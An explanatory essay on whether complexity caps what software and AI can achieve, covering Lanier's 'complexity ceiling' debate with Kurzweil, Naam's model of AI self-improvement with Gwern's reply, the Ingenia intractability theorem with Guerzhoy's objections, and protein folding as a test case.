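# Whether complexity limits how far software can model and extend human capability

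## The claim, the first reply, and how to state both so they can be tested

A limit argument is an argument that some form of complexity caps, or sharply slows, what computers can achieve. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, made one in a series of essays between 2000 and 2003. He argued that software had reached a "complexity ceiling", a size and intricacy beyond which people can no longer build working programs, and that faster machines would not raise it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who specialised in pattern recognition, replied in 2001 that growth in computing, together with self-organising software, would allow progress beyond any such point. People who share Kurzweil's expectation are scaling optimists.

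Lanier and Kurzweil both assumed that hardware would keep improving. Lanier cited a common version of Moore's Law, in which computation gets roughly twice as fast for the same money every 18 months. They disagreed about whether faster computers would lead to better models of living things and, through those models, to longer lives and greater abilities. In *How much can we handle?*, Lanier (2002) wrote that computers ought to be able to model complicated things, but that nobody could yet write software complicated enough to take advantage of the bigger machines. If he was right, faster processors alone would do little for medicine, whereas Kurzweil's view implies that they would do a great deal once software caught up.

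### Four meanings of complexity

The word "complexity" covers several different obstacles in this debate, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

- Size of a description: the number of symbols that it takes to specify something, such as the lines in a program or the letters in a genome. A short description can still produce elaborate behaviour. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, relied on this meaning when he argued from the modest size of the human genome that the brain's initial design is not extreme in its complexity.
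- Interaction among parts: how many parts affect one another, and how strongly. Ten modules form 45 possible pairs and a hundred modules form 4,950, so ten times the parts brings 110 times the pairs. Lanier (2001), in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, thought that the real dividing line ran between things with simple interfaces to their surroundings, which can follow Moore's Law, and things with complicated interfaces, which do not.
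- Computing cost: the number of steps in a calculation, and how fast that number rises with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem, doubling the problem quadruples the work.
- Research effort: the people, years and trials that it takes to find out what a program should contain. By Lanier's account, the first surgical simulation to reach the point of testable usability took 18 years and 5,000 patients. Faster processors could have shortened the calculations in that project, but they could not have supplied the patients.

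A cap also differs from a slowdown. Let Q stand for the quantity in dispute, say the size of the largest program that a team can keep working, and C for the computing power available. A cap means that Q never rises above some fixed value K, however large C becomes. A slowdown means that Q keeps rising, but more slowly than C. Kurzweil's own figures describe a slowdown. He put the doubling time of processor price-performance at about one year and that of software productivity at about six. At those rates, over thirty years price-performance grows by a factor of about a billion and software productivity by a factor of 32. Someone who had expected software to keep up with hardware might call that gap a ceiling, though both are still growing. A single working program larger than K would refute a cap, while confirming or refuting a slowdown takes years of measurements.

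### Lanier's argument

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, set out most of the premises. He added others in "The Complexity Ceiling", an essay of 2002 that Lewis, in *Phenotropic Programming?* (2018), quotes at length. Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe*, then traced the trouble back to the foundations of computer science. Together the three essays give this argument:

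1. Hardware improves exponentially, and the core techniques for writing software do not keep pace with it.
2. Work usually grows faster than data. Making a problem twice as large tends to make it take more than twice as long, and one slow part of a system can hold up all the rest.
3. Programmers join the parts of a program through protocols, codes that both sides must follow exactly. A small departure can therefore make the whole program fail. Lanier's name for this is brittleness: software "breaks before it bends".
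4. Once many people rely on a protocol, replacing it costs more than anyone will pay. This is lock-in.
5. The ideas inside the protocol become compulsory along with it. Lanier called this "sedimentation".
6. Engineers have to analyse and manage the code explicitly, and their capacity to do so does not grow with processor speed.
7. Software of this kind therefore has a ceiling, and faster computers alone will not lift it.

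The premise about computing time can be checked with arithmetic, using Lanier's example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. In about 1990 it took an hour; ten years later, on a much faster laptop with a much larger disk, it took all night. If speed and stored data both grew a hundredfold over the decade, as a doubling every eighteen months implies, work proportional to the data would still take an hour. Sorting, which takes time proportional to n log n, would take about 1.3 hours if the index grew from ten million entries to a billion. Something else must explain an eight-hour run, and Lanier's explanation was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Engineers can make those connections faster, so the example supports a slowdown but gives no reason to expect a cap.

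Lanier's example of lock-in was the computer file. According to Lanier, designers argued until the early 1980s over whether computers should have files at all, and the first, unreleased version of the Macintosh did without them. Then Unix, the Macintosh and Microsoft's systems all settled on files, and teachers stopped presenting the file as an invention. Later, in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006), he suggested measuring how bad the legacy problem was by how long it took for designs such as David Gelernter's Lifestreams, which organises a computer without files, to come into use. He added that he hoped he had been too pessimistic.

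The programmer Eric Raymond thought the whole idea mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, he argued that a supplier's hold over its customers ends once staying costs them more than leaving, as it did when the internet's TCP/IP protocols displaced proprietary networks. That case shows that a standard can be displaced, but its replacement was another protocol that everyone must follow. The historian George Dyson gave a better reason for doubt in an interview, Cultural Daily's *information is cheap meaning is expensive*. He remarked that biology also got stuck with one coding system, and that computer code is likewise very open beyond its original protocols. All the variety of life has arisen from a locked-in genetic code, so lock-in at the bottom of a system need not limit what people build above it.

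Whether the premises add up to a true limit depends on why software becomes unwieldy. Lanier asked whether the cause is human error or something in the nature of software, and he left the question open. He claimed only "metaphorical support" for an intrinsic cause. He observed that natural selection has never found a way to work quickly, and that in every layered system he knew of, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Raymond denied that living things set a standard of robustness. A single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects, and most genetic failures in people go unseen because the victims die in the womb. Researchers may be able to use an analogy with evolution to decide where to look for a limit, but they cannot use it to work out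 the limit's value.

### Joining a heart to a lung

"The Complexity Ceiling" contains the example that connects software to medicine, and Lewis reproduces most of it. One research team simulates a heart and another, working separately, simulates a lung. The teams then decide to couple their simulations. Normally they would agree on an application programming interface (API), which lists the information each program can get from the other and the control signals it can send.

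Lanier doubted that anyone could define an interface rich enough for everything that passes between a heart and a lung. He also thought that a working interface would later hold both simulations back. To illustrate his point, suppose the agreed message reports only that the heart has beaten, and the lung team later finds that the shape of the pressure wave matters. Both teams would then have to change their programs at the same time, as would everyone who had since built on the interface. Lanier expected this to be too expensive, so "thinking will stop" and the software will keep whatever the teams believed about hearts and lungs when they agreed on the interface.

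The obstacles in this example are interaction among parts and research effort. A processor a thousand times faster would speed up the coupled simulation but would not change the interface. Software teams do revise interfaces, though it takes effort. Lanier called such a revision effectively impossible but did not estimate how much effort it would take, so the example gives a mechanism without showing how strong it is.

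The end of *One Half a Manifesto* applies the argument to biotechnology. Lanier wrote that companies and laboratories were developing useful databases and modelling programs, but in isolation, and that sleep-deprived researchers would go on carrying data between them. Designing a particular change to DNA and checking it thoroughly would probably remain immensely difficult, for much the same reasons that large programs are. He guessed that near-immortality would be cheap if information technology got much better and expensive if software stayed as bad as it was. He set no maximum age and did not claim that complexity rules out longer lives. He feared that the very rich would buy them and become something like a separate species. He also saw bad software as some protection, since cheap control over biology would make biological weapons cheap too. Lifespan figures alone therefore cannot settle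 his claim, and the cost of designing and testing a treatment is closer to what he meant.

### Phenotropic software and the objections to it

In his 2003 essay, Lanier blamed brittleness on a choice of metaphor. The founders of computer science had modelled information on signals in a wire. A wire carries one value at a time, so sender and receiver must agree on a code beforehand, and the meaning of a bit depends on when it arrives. An eye takes in many points at once, and each point gets part of its meaning from the others. Lanier wanted to build large programs that worked more like an eye. He called the approach "phenotropic", from *pheno-*, for outward appearance, and *-tropic*, which he took to mean interaction.

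Each module of a phenotropic program presents a surface of many values. Other modules recognise patterns on that surface, predict what will appear next and use their errors to improve. In the heart and lung case, the lung program would sample temperature, pressure and chemistry at points on the simulated heart, as if with physical sensors, and would infer a beat from the movement of fluid and tissue. A small error would make the result slightly worse instead of stopping the program. Programmers would still write each module by traditional methods and keep it small. Recognising patterns between modules would take a good deal of computing power. Lanier had a face tracker that drove an animated head, and he was testing whether mismatches between the head's predicted movements and the camera image could tune the tracker automatically. He had no results for large programs, and called the gain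 in reliability a "fond hope, which remains to be tested".

Lewis sympathised with the aim but found several gaps. If the lung program can already measure pressure at the heart's surface, it is unclear what recognising a "beat" adds. The face tracker could check itself against a partner that turned its output back into video, but the heart and the lung have no such partner. Each simulation might still have ordinary code behind its surface, as hard for people to change as before. Lewis also wondered whether modules that keep retuning themselves could form a stable system. By 2018, little work had followed from the idea. His Google Scholar search for "phenotropic" produced 104 results, most of them from pharmacology, though the rest included a cluster of work on networks that identify household appliances by their pattern of energy use. He did see the principle in everyday user interfaces,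 such as the library catalogue that guessed the right author when he typed "lanier jared".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had criticised by name, objected twice. In a comment that McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, passed on to a mailing list, Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the technologists' dream was impossible, or dangerous because it might succeed. Dennett preferred to read Lanier as saying that they would fail at what they dreamed of and create something else that was evil. Anyone who proposes a limit faces the same question, because a limit that blocks a project also blocks whatever harm its success would bring. Dennett was curter about the 2003 essay. Lewis quotes him as finding a few interesting ideas in it, but "nothing to reply to" until Lanier cleaned them up. This seems fair as a complaint about form, because Lanier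 never states in that essay how large a program has to be before it reaches the limit.

Dyson disputed Lanier's history. In a comment that Lewis also quotes, he pointed out that Turing, Wiener and von Neumann had taken a deep interest in probabilistic designs, and that von Neumann had written to Wiener in 1946 that the nervous system is not purely digital. This correction does not affect the claimed limit, since programmers built the industry on exact codes whatever the founders had in mind. Dyson's comment of 2000, which McCarty reproduces, makes a stronger objection. Von Neumann had written about making reliable organisms out of unreliable components, and Dyson held that bad code on good hardware is equivalent to good code on bad hardware. On his view, crashes and forgotten subroutines push software towards designs that tolerate faults, as molecular biology does. In *CODE*, Dyson and Brockman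 add that no one could engineer something like Windows 95 from scratch, and that its makers had to build it up from parts that already worked. If so, no engineer has to understand the whole, which weakens the premise about limited powers of analysis.

Lanier had already addressed part of this. He wrote that more than a decade of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results, but nothing that improved software in general. Dyson did not say how fast the improvement would come.

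### Kurzweil's reply

Lanier (2000) had followed his manifesto with *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, in which he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing the points that fitted his exponential curves. He wrote that a pessimist could draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier accepted that exponential growth occurs, but expected each instance to be local and to reach a limit.

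Kurzweil answered that the curves only became clearer as he added points. He attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", his colleague Lucas Hendrich's phrase. He meant that people immersed in a present difficulty fail to see where their field is heading. His example was the human genome. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and the announced goal of finishing in fifteen years looked hopeless to them. At a constant rate the job would take ten thousand years, but if output doubles every year, the total passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year. This arithmetic is a good reason not to project today's rate in a straight line, but it doesn't establish whether software is doubling in the same way, which was the point at issue.

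Kurzweil argued that growth outlasts the limits of any one technology because new technologies replace old ones in a succession of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. The approaching limit adds to the pressure to find a successor. He counted five such technologies in a century of computing, all of them hardware, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional computing, which is also hardware.

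For software, he drew on his forty years as a developer. Teams of three or four people now did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. From such experience, he estimated that productivity doubled about every six years. He also compared speech recognition packages. In 1985, a $5,000 package had a vocabulary of 1,000 words; in 2001, a $50 package had 100,000. Words per dollar rose ten-thousandfold, doubling roughly every fourteen months, five times as fast as his estimate for productivity. The two figures are compatible because words per dollar reflects cheaper processors and a bigger market as well as better programs, while productivity refers to what programmers produce. Using the speech figure as the pace of software would give a much faster forecast than using the productivity figure.

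Kurzweil attributed the slow response of new programs to users, who keep asking for more functions and so use up each gain in speed. He also denied that complex software has to be brittle. Programs land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care, and he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. Lanier's claim was narrower. He had called it essentially impossible to get complex tasks done in a way that is both reliable and modifiable, but added that engineers could approximate the goal at great expense. Kurzweil did not mention what landing software costs to write or change, so it may be one of these expensive approximations.

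The strongest part of Kurzweil's reply to Lanier concerns systems that nobody programs rule by rule. Neural networks, Markov models and genetic algorithms organise themselves and can behave in subtle ways that their designers did not predict. Kurzweil regarded them as one important way to make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic, though not an easy short cut. He expected brain research to supply many of the designs and to produce detailed models of the brain's regions within thirty years. If such methods work at scale, engineers no longer have to analyse every part of what they build, so their limited capacity to do so no longer determines how far software can advance.

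Lanier's phenotropic modules, which guess, predict and tune themselves, closely resemble these systems, and by 2003 he and Kurzweil were recommending similar methods. Kurzweil believed the methods already worked and would scale with computing power, while Lanier believed large programs first needed a new architecture and some years of experiments to find out whether it helped.

### A form that evidence can settle

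A limit argument becomes testable once its proponent specifies five details: which meaning of complexity it concerns, which quantity is capped, which resource sets the cap, the cap's value and the date it takes hold, and what would count as escaping the limit rather than refuting it. A scaling optimist needs to specify the same details, with a growth rate in place of the cap. The essays of 2000 to 2003 include some of these details.

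| | Lanier, 2000–2003 | Kurzweil, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of complexity | Interaction among the parts of a program, and the effort of understanding them; computing cost as a further burden | Interaction and size, which self-organising methods can increase without brittleness |
| Quantity | The largest program that people can keep both reliable and open to change | Software output per programmer; machine intelligence at the human level |
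| Resource | Engineers' capacity to analyse code explicitly | Price-performance of computing, and knowledge of the brain |
| Value and date | No value in these essays, though he elsewhere spoke of limits in lines of code; ceiling already in force in 2002 | Output doubles about every six years; $1,000 buys enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, and the software follows around 2030 |
| Escape | Software of a different kind; "unforeseen intellectual achievements" | A new technology each time an old one levels off |

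Lanier gives few numbers in his column, but he makes one dated forecast. He wrote in 2000 that if Moore's Law held for another twenty or thirty years, the upkeep of computers would take up the efforts of almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". He was half joking, but a labour survey could check the forecast between 2020 and 2030.

A stricter version of his main claim might be that the maximum size of program a team can maintain, at a given failure rate and cost per change, stopped increasing around 2002. The claim would cover only code that people write and read line by line and join through exact protocols. A larger program of the same kind that was at least as reliable and no more expensive to change would refute it. Kurzweil's claim is easier to make testable. If output per programmer doubles every six years, it should be eight times as high by 2019 and sixteen times as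 high by 2025, on whatever measure is fixed beforehand. His claim about self-organising methods needs a separate test of whether such systems fail more abruptly as they grow.

Kurzweil can explain any plateau as the pause before a new technology starts the next S-curve. Without a date, that reply cannot be refuted, but his own dates largely fix this. If hardware has reached the level he specified and the software of human intelligence still has not arrived some years after 2030, he was wrong at least about the timing, even if he promises further paradigms.

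Lewis quotes Lanier as saying that the complexity of software is limited by engineers' ability to analyse and manage it explicitly, and that they had therefore already reached "the complexity ceiling of software as we know it". The phrase "as we know it" confines the claim to one way of making programs. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from training on data, so however well it performs, Lanier could reply that it is not software as people knew it in 2002.

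That protection weakens the claim. A ceiling on hand-written code may not apply to computing as a whole, so the claim no longer supports the conclusion that faster machines will fail to produce good models of hearts, cells or people. A learned system might produce them. The clause could also make the claim untestable, since any counterexample could be called a new kind of software. Fixing the boundary in advance, as the stricter version above does, prevents this. A bigger hand-written operating system then counts against the ceiling, a trained network counts as a new kind of software, and in a mixed system only the hand-written part is evidence either way.

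In 2000 Lanier had taken a position that was easier to refute. He doubted that a neural network running on Linux could grow with Moore's Law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system, because he thought layers that change quickly do not change much. He would not rely on Darwinian evolution to write code either. He also thought that computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if the past half century of software was any guide to the next, which extends the forecast to about 2050. Learning was thus among the methods he expected to fall short. Evidence that trained networks can write varied, working programs would therefore count against the 2000 manifesto but not against the 2002 sentence.

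## Checking proofs that a task is too hard to compute

Lanier based his ceiling on what he had seen of programmers and their tools. Other arguments for a limit start from computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of the resources that computation requires, and people still make them. For example, Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes computational hardness as a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a hardness theorem is correct, but it is harder to tell whether the theorem covers the problem that people need to solve.

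### How cost grows with size

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of atoms in a molecule or stops on a delivery route. If a computer becomes a thousand times faster and the work grows with n², the largest problem it can finish in a day becomes about 32 times larger, because 32² is roughly 1,000. If the work grows with n³, the largest problem becomes 10 times larger. If the work grows with 2ⁿ, doubling with each added unit, the largest problem grows by only about ten units, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In the table, the original computer can handle at most 100 units.

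| Work grows with | Largest size now | With 1,000 times the computing | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| n² | 100 | about 3,200 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | about 110 | about 120 |

For an input of size n, running times such as n² and n³ are polynomial, and 2ⁿ is exponential. A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but the time needed grows too fast for anyone to solve large cases exactly. The usual example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about two years, and nearly forty years for twenty-one cities. Better methods avoid checking every trip, but nobody has found one that is fast for every set of cities.

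Computer scientists classify this problem as NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time. For example, checking that a proposed round trip is shorter than 5,000 kilometres only requires adding up its length, though finding out whether a map has such a trip may be very hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

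NP-hardness normally concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem correctly on every input, but one might still succeed on nearly all the inputs that arise in practice. NP-hardness also describes only how running time grows with input size, so it does not establish the size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve.

### Naam's model of self-improving AI

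In 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts for a fellow novelist, Charlie Stross, that used this mathematics to argue against a "hard takeoff". In that scenario, an AI improves itself or designs successors so quickly that a vastly superior intelligence appears almost at once. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised both posts but compared the question to Drake's equation for alien civilisations, a series of probabilities whose values nobody knows precisely. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and gives the fullest reply.

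Naam pointed out that simulating molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. He thought designing a mind was probably at least as hard. If it is an n² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is 70 per cent of 2. The calculation assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build only an AI with an intelligence of 1, but the team in his example built one with an intelligence of 2. Gwern adds that the AI could do better than 70 per cent by copying itself.

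Naam's second post removed the inconsistency. It used a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence means the ability to do AI research and a designer at level 1 can build level 2. If difficulty rises with the square of the level, a designer with twice the ability can reach a level √2 times higher, which gives a simple rule:

next level = 2 × √(current level)

The levels start at 1 and rise to 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. Each step is smaller than the last, and the sequence converges on 4, where applying the rule gives 4 again. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

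The limit depends on the exponent. If difficulty rises with the cube of the level, the sequence stops at 2.83. With an exponent of 1.5 it stops at 8, and with an exponent of 1.1 it stops at 2,048. Non-linear difficulty could therefore allow anything from a modest improvement to an enormous one. Naam had no measurements of how quickly research gets harder, which are the only way to determine the exponent.

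The existence of the limit depends on a different assumption, that each generation has the same amount of computing. Suppose instead that the hardware doubles with each generation and that a designer's output is proportional to ability multiplied by hardware. The rule becomes:

next level = 2 × √(current level × hardware)

If hardware grows from 1 to 2 to 4 units and difficulty still rises with the square, the levels are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and they keep doubling for as long as the hardware does. If difficulty rises with the cube, growth settles at about 41 per cent per generation, which is slower but also has no limit. Fixed computing therefore causes the cap, while non-linear difficulty alone only slows growth. Naam mentioned that his curves left out new hardware arriving over time, although he thought they included any hardware the AI designed for itself.

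Naam's assumption was reasonable for the scenario he was attacking, because nobody can double the world's stock of processors in an afternoon. If hardware takes 18 months to double, each generation in the second calculation has to wait 18 months for its machines, so the levels rise at the pace of the chip industry. If his exponent is realistic, the model supports his doubts about a takeoff "in the blink of an eye", but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop over decades. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for self-improvement that explodes, multiplies the speed of progress without exploding, or fizzles out. Naam treated the failure of the explosive case as if it meant that self-improvement must fizzle out.

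### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern reconstructs the wider argument as a chain of claims. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse. Any agent can solve only small instances of these tasks, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Slightly larger solutions bring slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. The conclusion depends on every claim, and Gwern thinks nearly all of them fail.

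The claim that important tasks are hard usually rests on proofs about methods that are exact, general and reliable in the worst case. People rarely need a method with all three properties. Programs have solved travelling-salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities, although checking every possible trip is impractical with just 21. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Mathematicians can establish this without knowing the shortest route, by calculating a length that no route can be shorter than. Planning programs translate their tasks into logical formulas and have handled formulas with more than 100 million clauses, although solving such formulas is NP-hard, like the travelling-salesman problem.

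Engineers can also change the task. A warehouse robot that steers badly does much better once someone paints lines on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that results in complexity theory mostly describe fully general, deterministic solutions as problems grow without limit, and so set no practical bound on AI or people.

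Two agents can also face the same growth in required computation and still perform very differently. Complexity theory deliberately leaves out constant factors, such as processor speed and code quality, which can differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent can also acquire more machines. Gwern argues that a thousand or a million times more computing would carry an AI well past the point where this growth had stopped it. As the table above shows, a millionfold increase lets an agent solve an n² problem a thousand times larger, but a 2ⁿ problem only about twenty units larger. If a task really is exponential and needs an exact answer, faster hardware helps very little, and the agent has to approximate the answer or change the task.

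Small differences in performance can have large effects. A shipping company that removes the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes gains a great deal if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern also notes that humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans transformed the planet. Software that is no better than a person at any single task can still change an economy, because people can copy it onto as many machines as they can afford.

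Chess and Go had already weakened a similar argument by the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who thought the hardness of some mathematical problems would keep people in work. Go, played on boards of any size, is at least as hard as the problems in NP. Programs still beat the best human players because they only had to play better than people, not perfectly.

These examples show that an NP-hard problem is not necessarily out of reach, but they do not show that any particular goal is within reach. Success with delivery routes reveals little about the difficulty of designing a better mind, which nobody has expressed as a mathematical problem whose difficulty grows at a known rate. Gwern cites the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the US National Security Agency defeated encryption by intercepting computers in the post, planting bugs, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software,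 mostly without any theoretical breakthrough. The agency often got what it wanted despite the hardness of the mathematics. But it used these methods because breaking good encryption directly required too much computation, and in that sense the limit was real. Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to derive a limit on AI from the computation a problem requires must connect that requirement to performance on actual tasks, and then to economic or military results. Naam did not make these connections, and Gwern does not make them for the opposite conclusion.

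### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. She has perfect data, any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. The researchers claimed to prove formally that her task is still intractable.

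The formal version has three main parts:

- The data. Dr Ingenia can draw as many pairs as she likes from a probability distribution D. Each pair consists of a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour that a person might show in it. In the informal account, human thinking generates D.
- The program. She must find a program A no longer than some limit K. A itself may run quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding it.
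- Success. For each situation there is a set Bₛ of behaviours that a person might show, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Choosing at random succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Her program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), where ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. Her method has to find such a program only with a probability that meets the same kind of minimum.

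The standard for success is very low. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, guessing is right half the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the required margin over guessing is 1/n², a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time passes.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. Here the hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, which comes from a theorem Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022. The input is a set of n-bit strings sampled from a distribution, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that one of two statements is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which statement is true. Hirahara showed that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

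Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run her method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program beats guessing by a clear margin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

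All of this would take polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method can exist. The argument depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

They concluded from it that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are at best "decoys" whose likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. They extended this to substantial capacities such as language, perception and reasoning, and rejected the idea of learning human cognition piece by piece and then assembling the pieces.

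### Where the proof and the conclusion part

The gap is in the first step of the reduction. Perfect-vs-Chance can involve any distribution from which a computer can draw samples, including ones that mathematicians construct to be as difficult as possible. The proof assumes that Dr Ingenia's method will succeed on such a distribution, but the method only had to learn human behaviour and may be useless for anything else. This is the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the pairs in the data are distributed.

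Every line of the proof would still work if the situations were photographs and the behaviours were the names of the objects in them. The proof would then show that no feasible method can train a program to name objects in photographs even slightly better than chance, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. The error would be the same in both cases, because a method that works on photographs of the world does not have to work on every imaginable assignment of names to pixels.

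The low standard for success also causes a problem. The theorem is supposed to rule out even a tiny success, but for human behaviour a tiny success looks easy. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are as predictable as the reply to a greeting, and that in all the others a program can only guess between two options. It will be right 50.5 per cent of the time, well above the 50.01 per cent in the earlier example. To rescue the result, someone would have to show that almost all human behaviour looks random to any feasible learner. People can follow instructions that produce very unpredictable output, such as encrypting a message with pen and paper, but they spend little of their time doing so.

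Guerzhoy sees two basic barriers to repairing the proof. First, a proof about human-like behaviour needs a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Restricting the theorem to a subset of human behaviour doesn't avoid this problem, because someone then has to define the subset. Second, a proof has to account for the particular learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data equally well. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and 8 expects 10, although infinitely many rules fit those numbers and give a different one next. Whether a task is learnable depends on how well the learner's bias suits it.

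*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's objection in 2026. Guerzhoy's workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, says the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, systems of this kind cannot learn some functions that a computer can sample quickly. This limit rules out a universal learner that finds every short rule hidden in data, which is a different claim from the one about human-like AI.

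In the same paper, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the type of obstacle they propose. A critic may argue that no computer can produce human-level language, that computing it takes too long, that a system cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data, that the model cannot represent it, or that it is not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments, including the Ingenia theorem, are really about learning. The sorting helps because each claim needs different evidence. For example, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no obtainable model can capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people, and a theorem about learning would not settle that claim.

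Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Even if a computer could think in principle, it doesn't follow that anyone can build one that does, and an engineer who promises success should give a reason. But Van Rooij and colleagues also require that engineer to have a tractable procedure that provably finds the program, which is too strict. Nobody had a guarantee of a fast solution to the map of 85,900 cities before someone solved it. Success is uncertain without a guarantee, but that doesn't make it astronomically unlikely.

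### Would the proof also rule out people?

Children learn to behave like other people partly by observing them. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation. On that assumption, a child is a computer that learns human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples. If their theorem applied to every such learner, children could not do this. The natural reply is that children inherit brains that favour the right patterns. But that is an inductive bias, and if an inherited bias can make the task feasible for a child, a designed one might make it feasible for a machine.

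One could answer that only evolution could have found the right bias. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP, an unusual but respectable position, is more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence. But he allows for a selection effect, since anyone discussing the event would have to be on a planet where it had happened.

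His dilemma is weaker than it looks. Intractability describes how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, and evolution produced brains of one particular size, over billions of years and in a huge number of organisms. A single success at a fixed size is compatible with exponential growth, just as someone can solve a 20-city map by brute force in two years. The existence of people shows that producing a human-level mind takes no more computation than evolution used, but not that engineers can do that much computation or find a method that needs less.

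### Protein folding as a test case

Naam included protein folding among his hard problems and wrote that some important versions of it are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists wanted to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence.

The hardness results concern a simplified model. Each link in the chain either avoids or attracts water, and each must sit on a grid point. The best fold puts as many water-avoiding links as possible next to each other. On a cubic grid, each extra link multiplies the number of possible folds by about 4.7, so a chain of 100 links has around 10⁶⁷ of them. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

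In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with nearly three ångströms for the next-best method. For many single proteins, its prediction was about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

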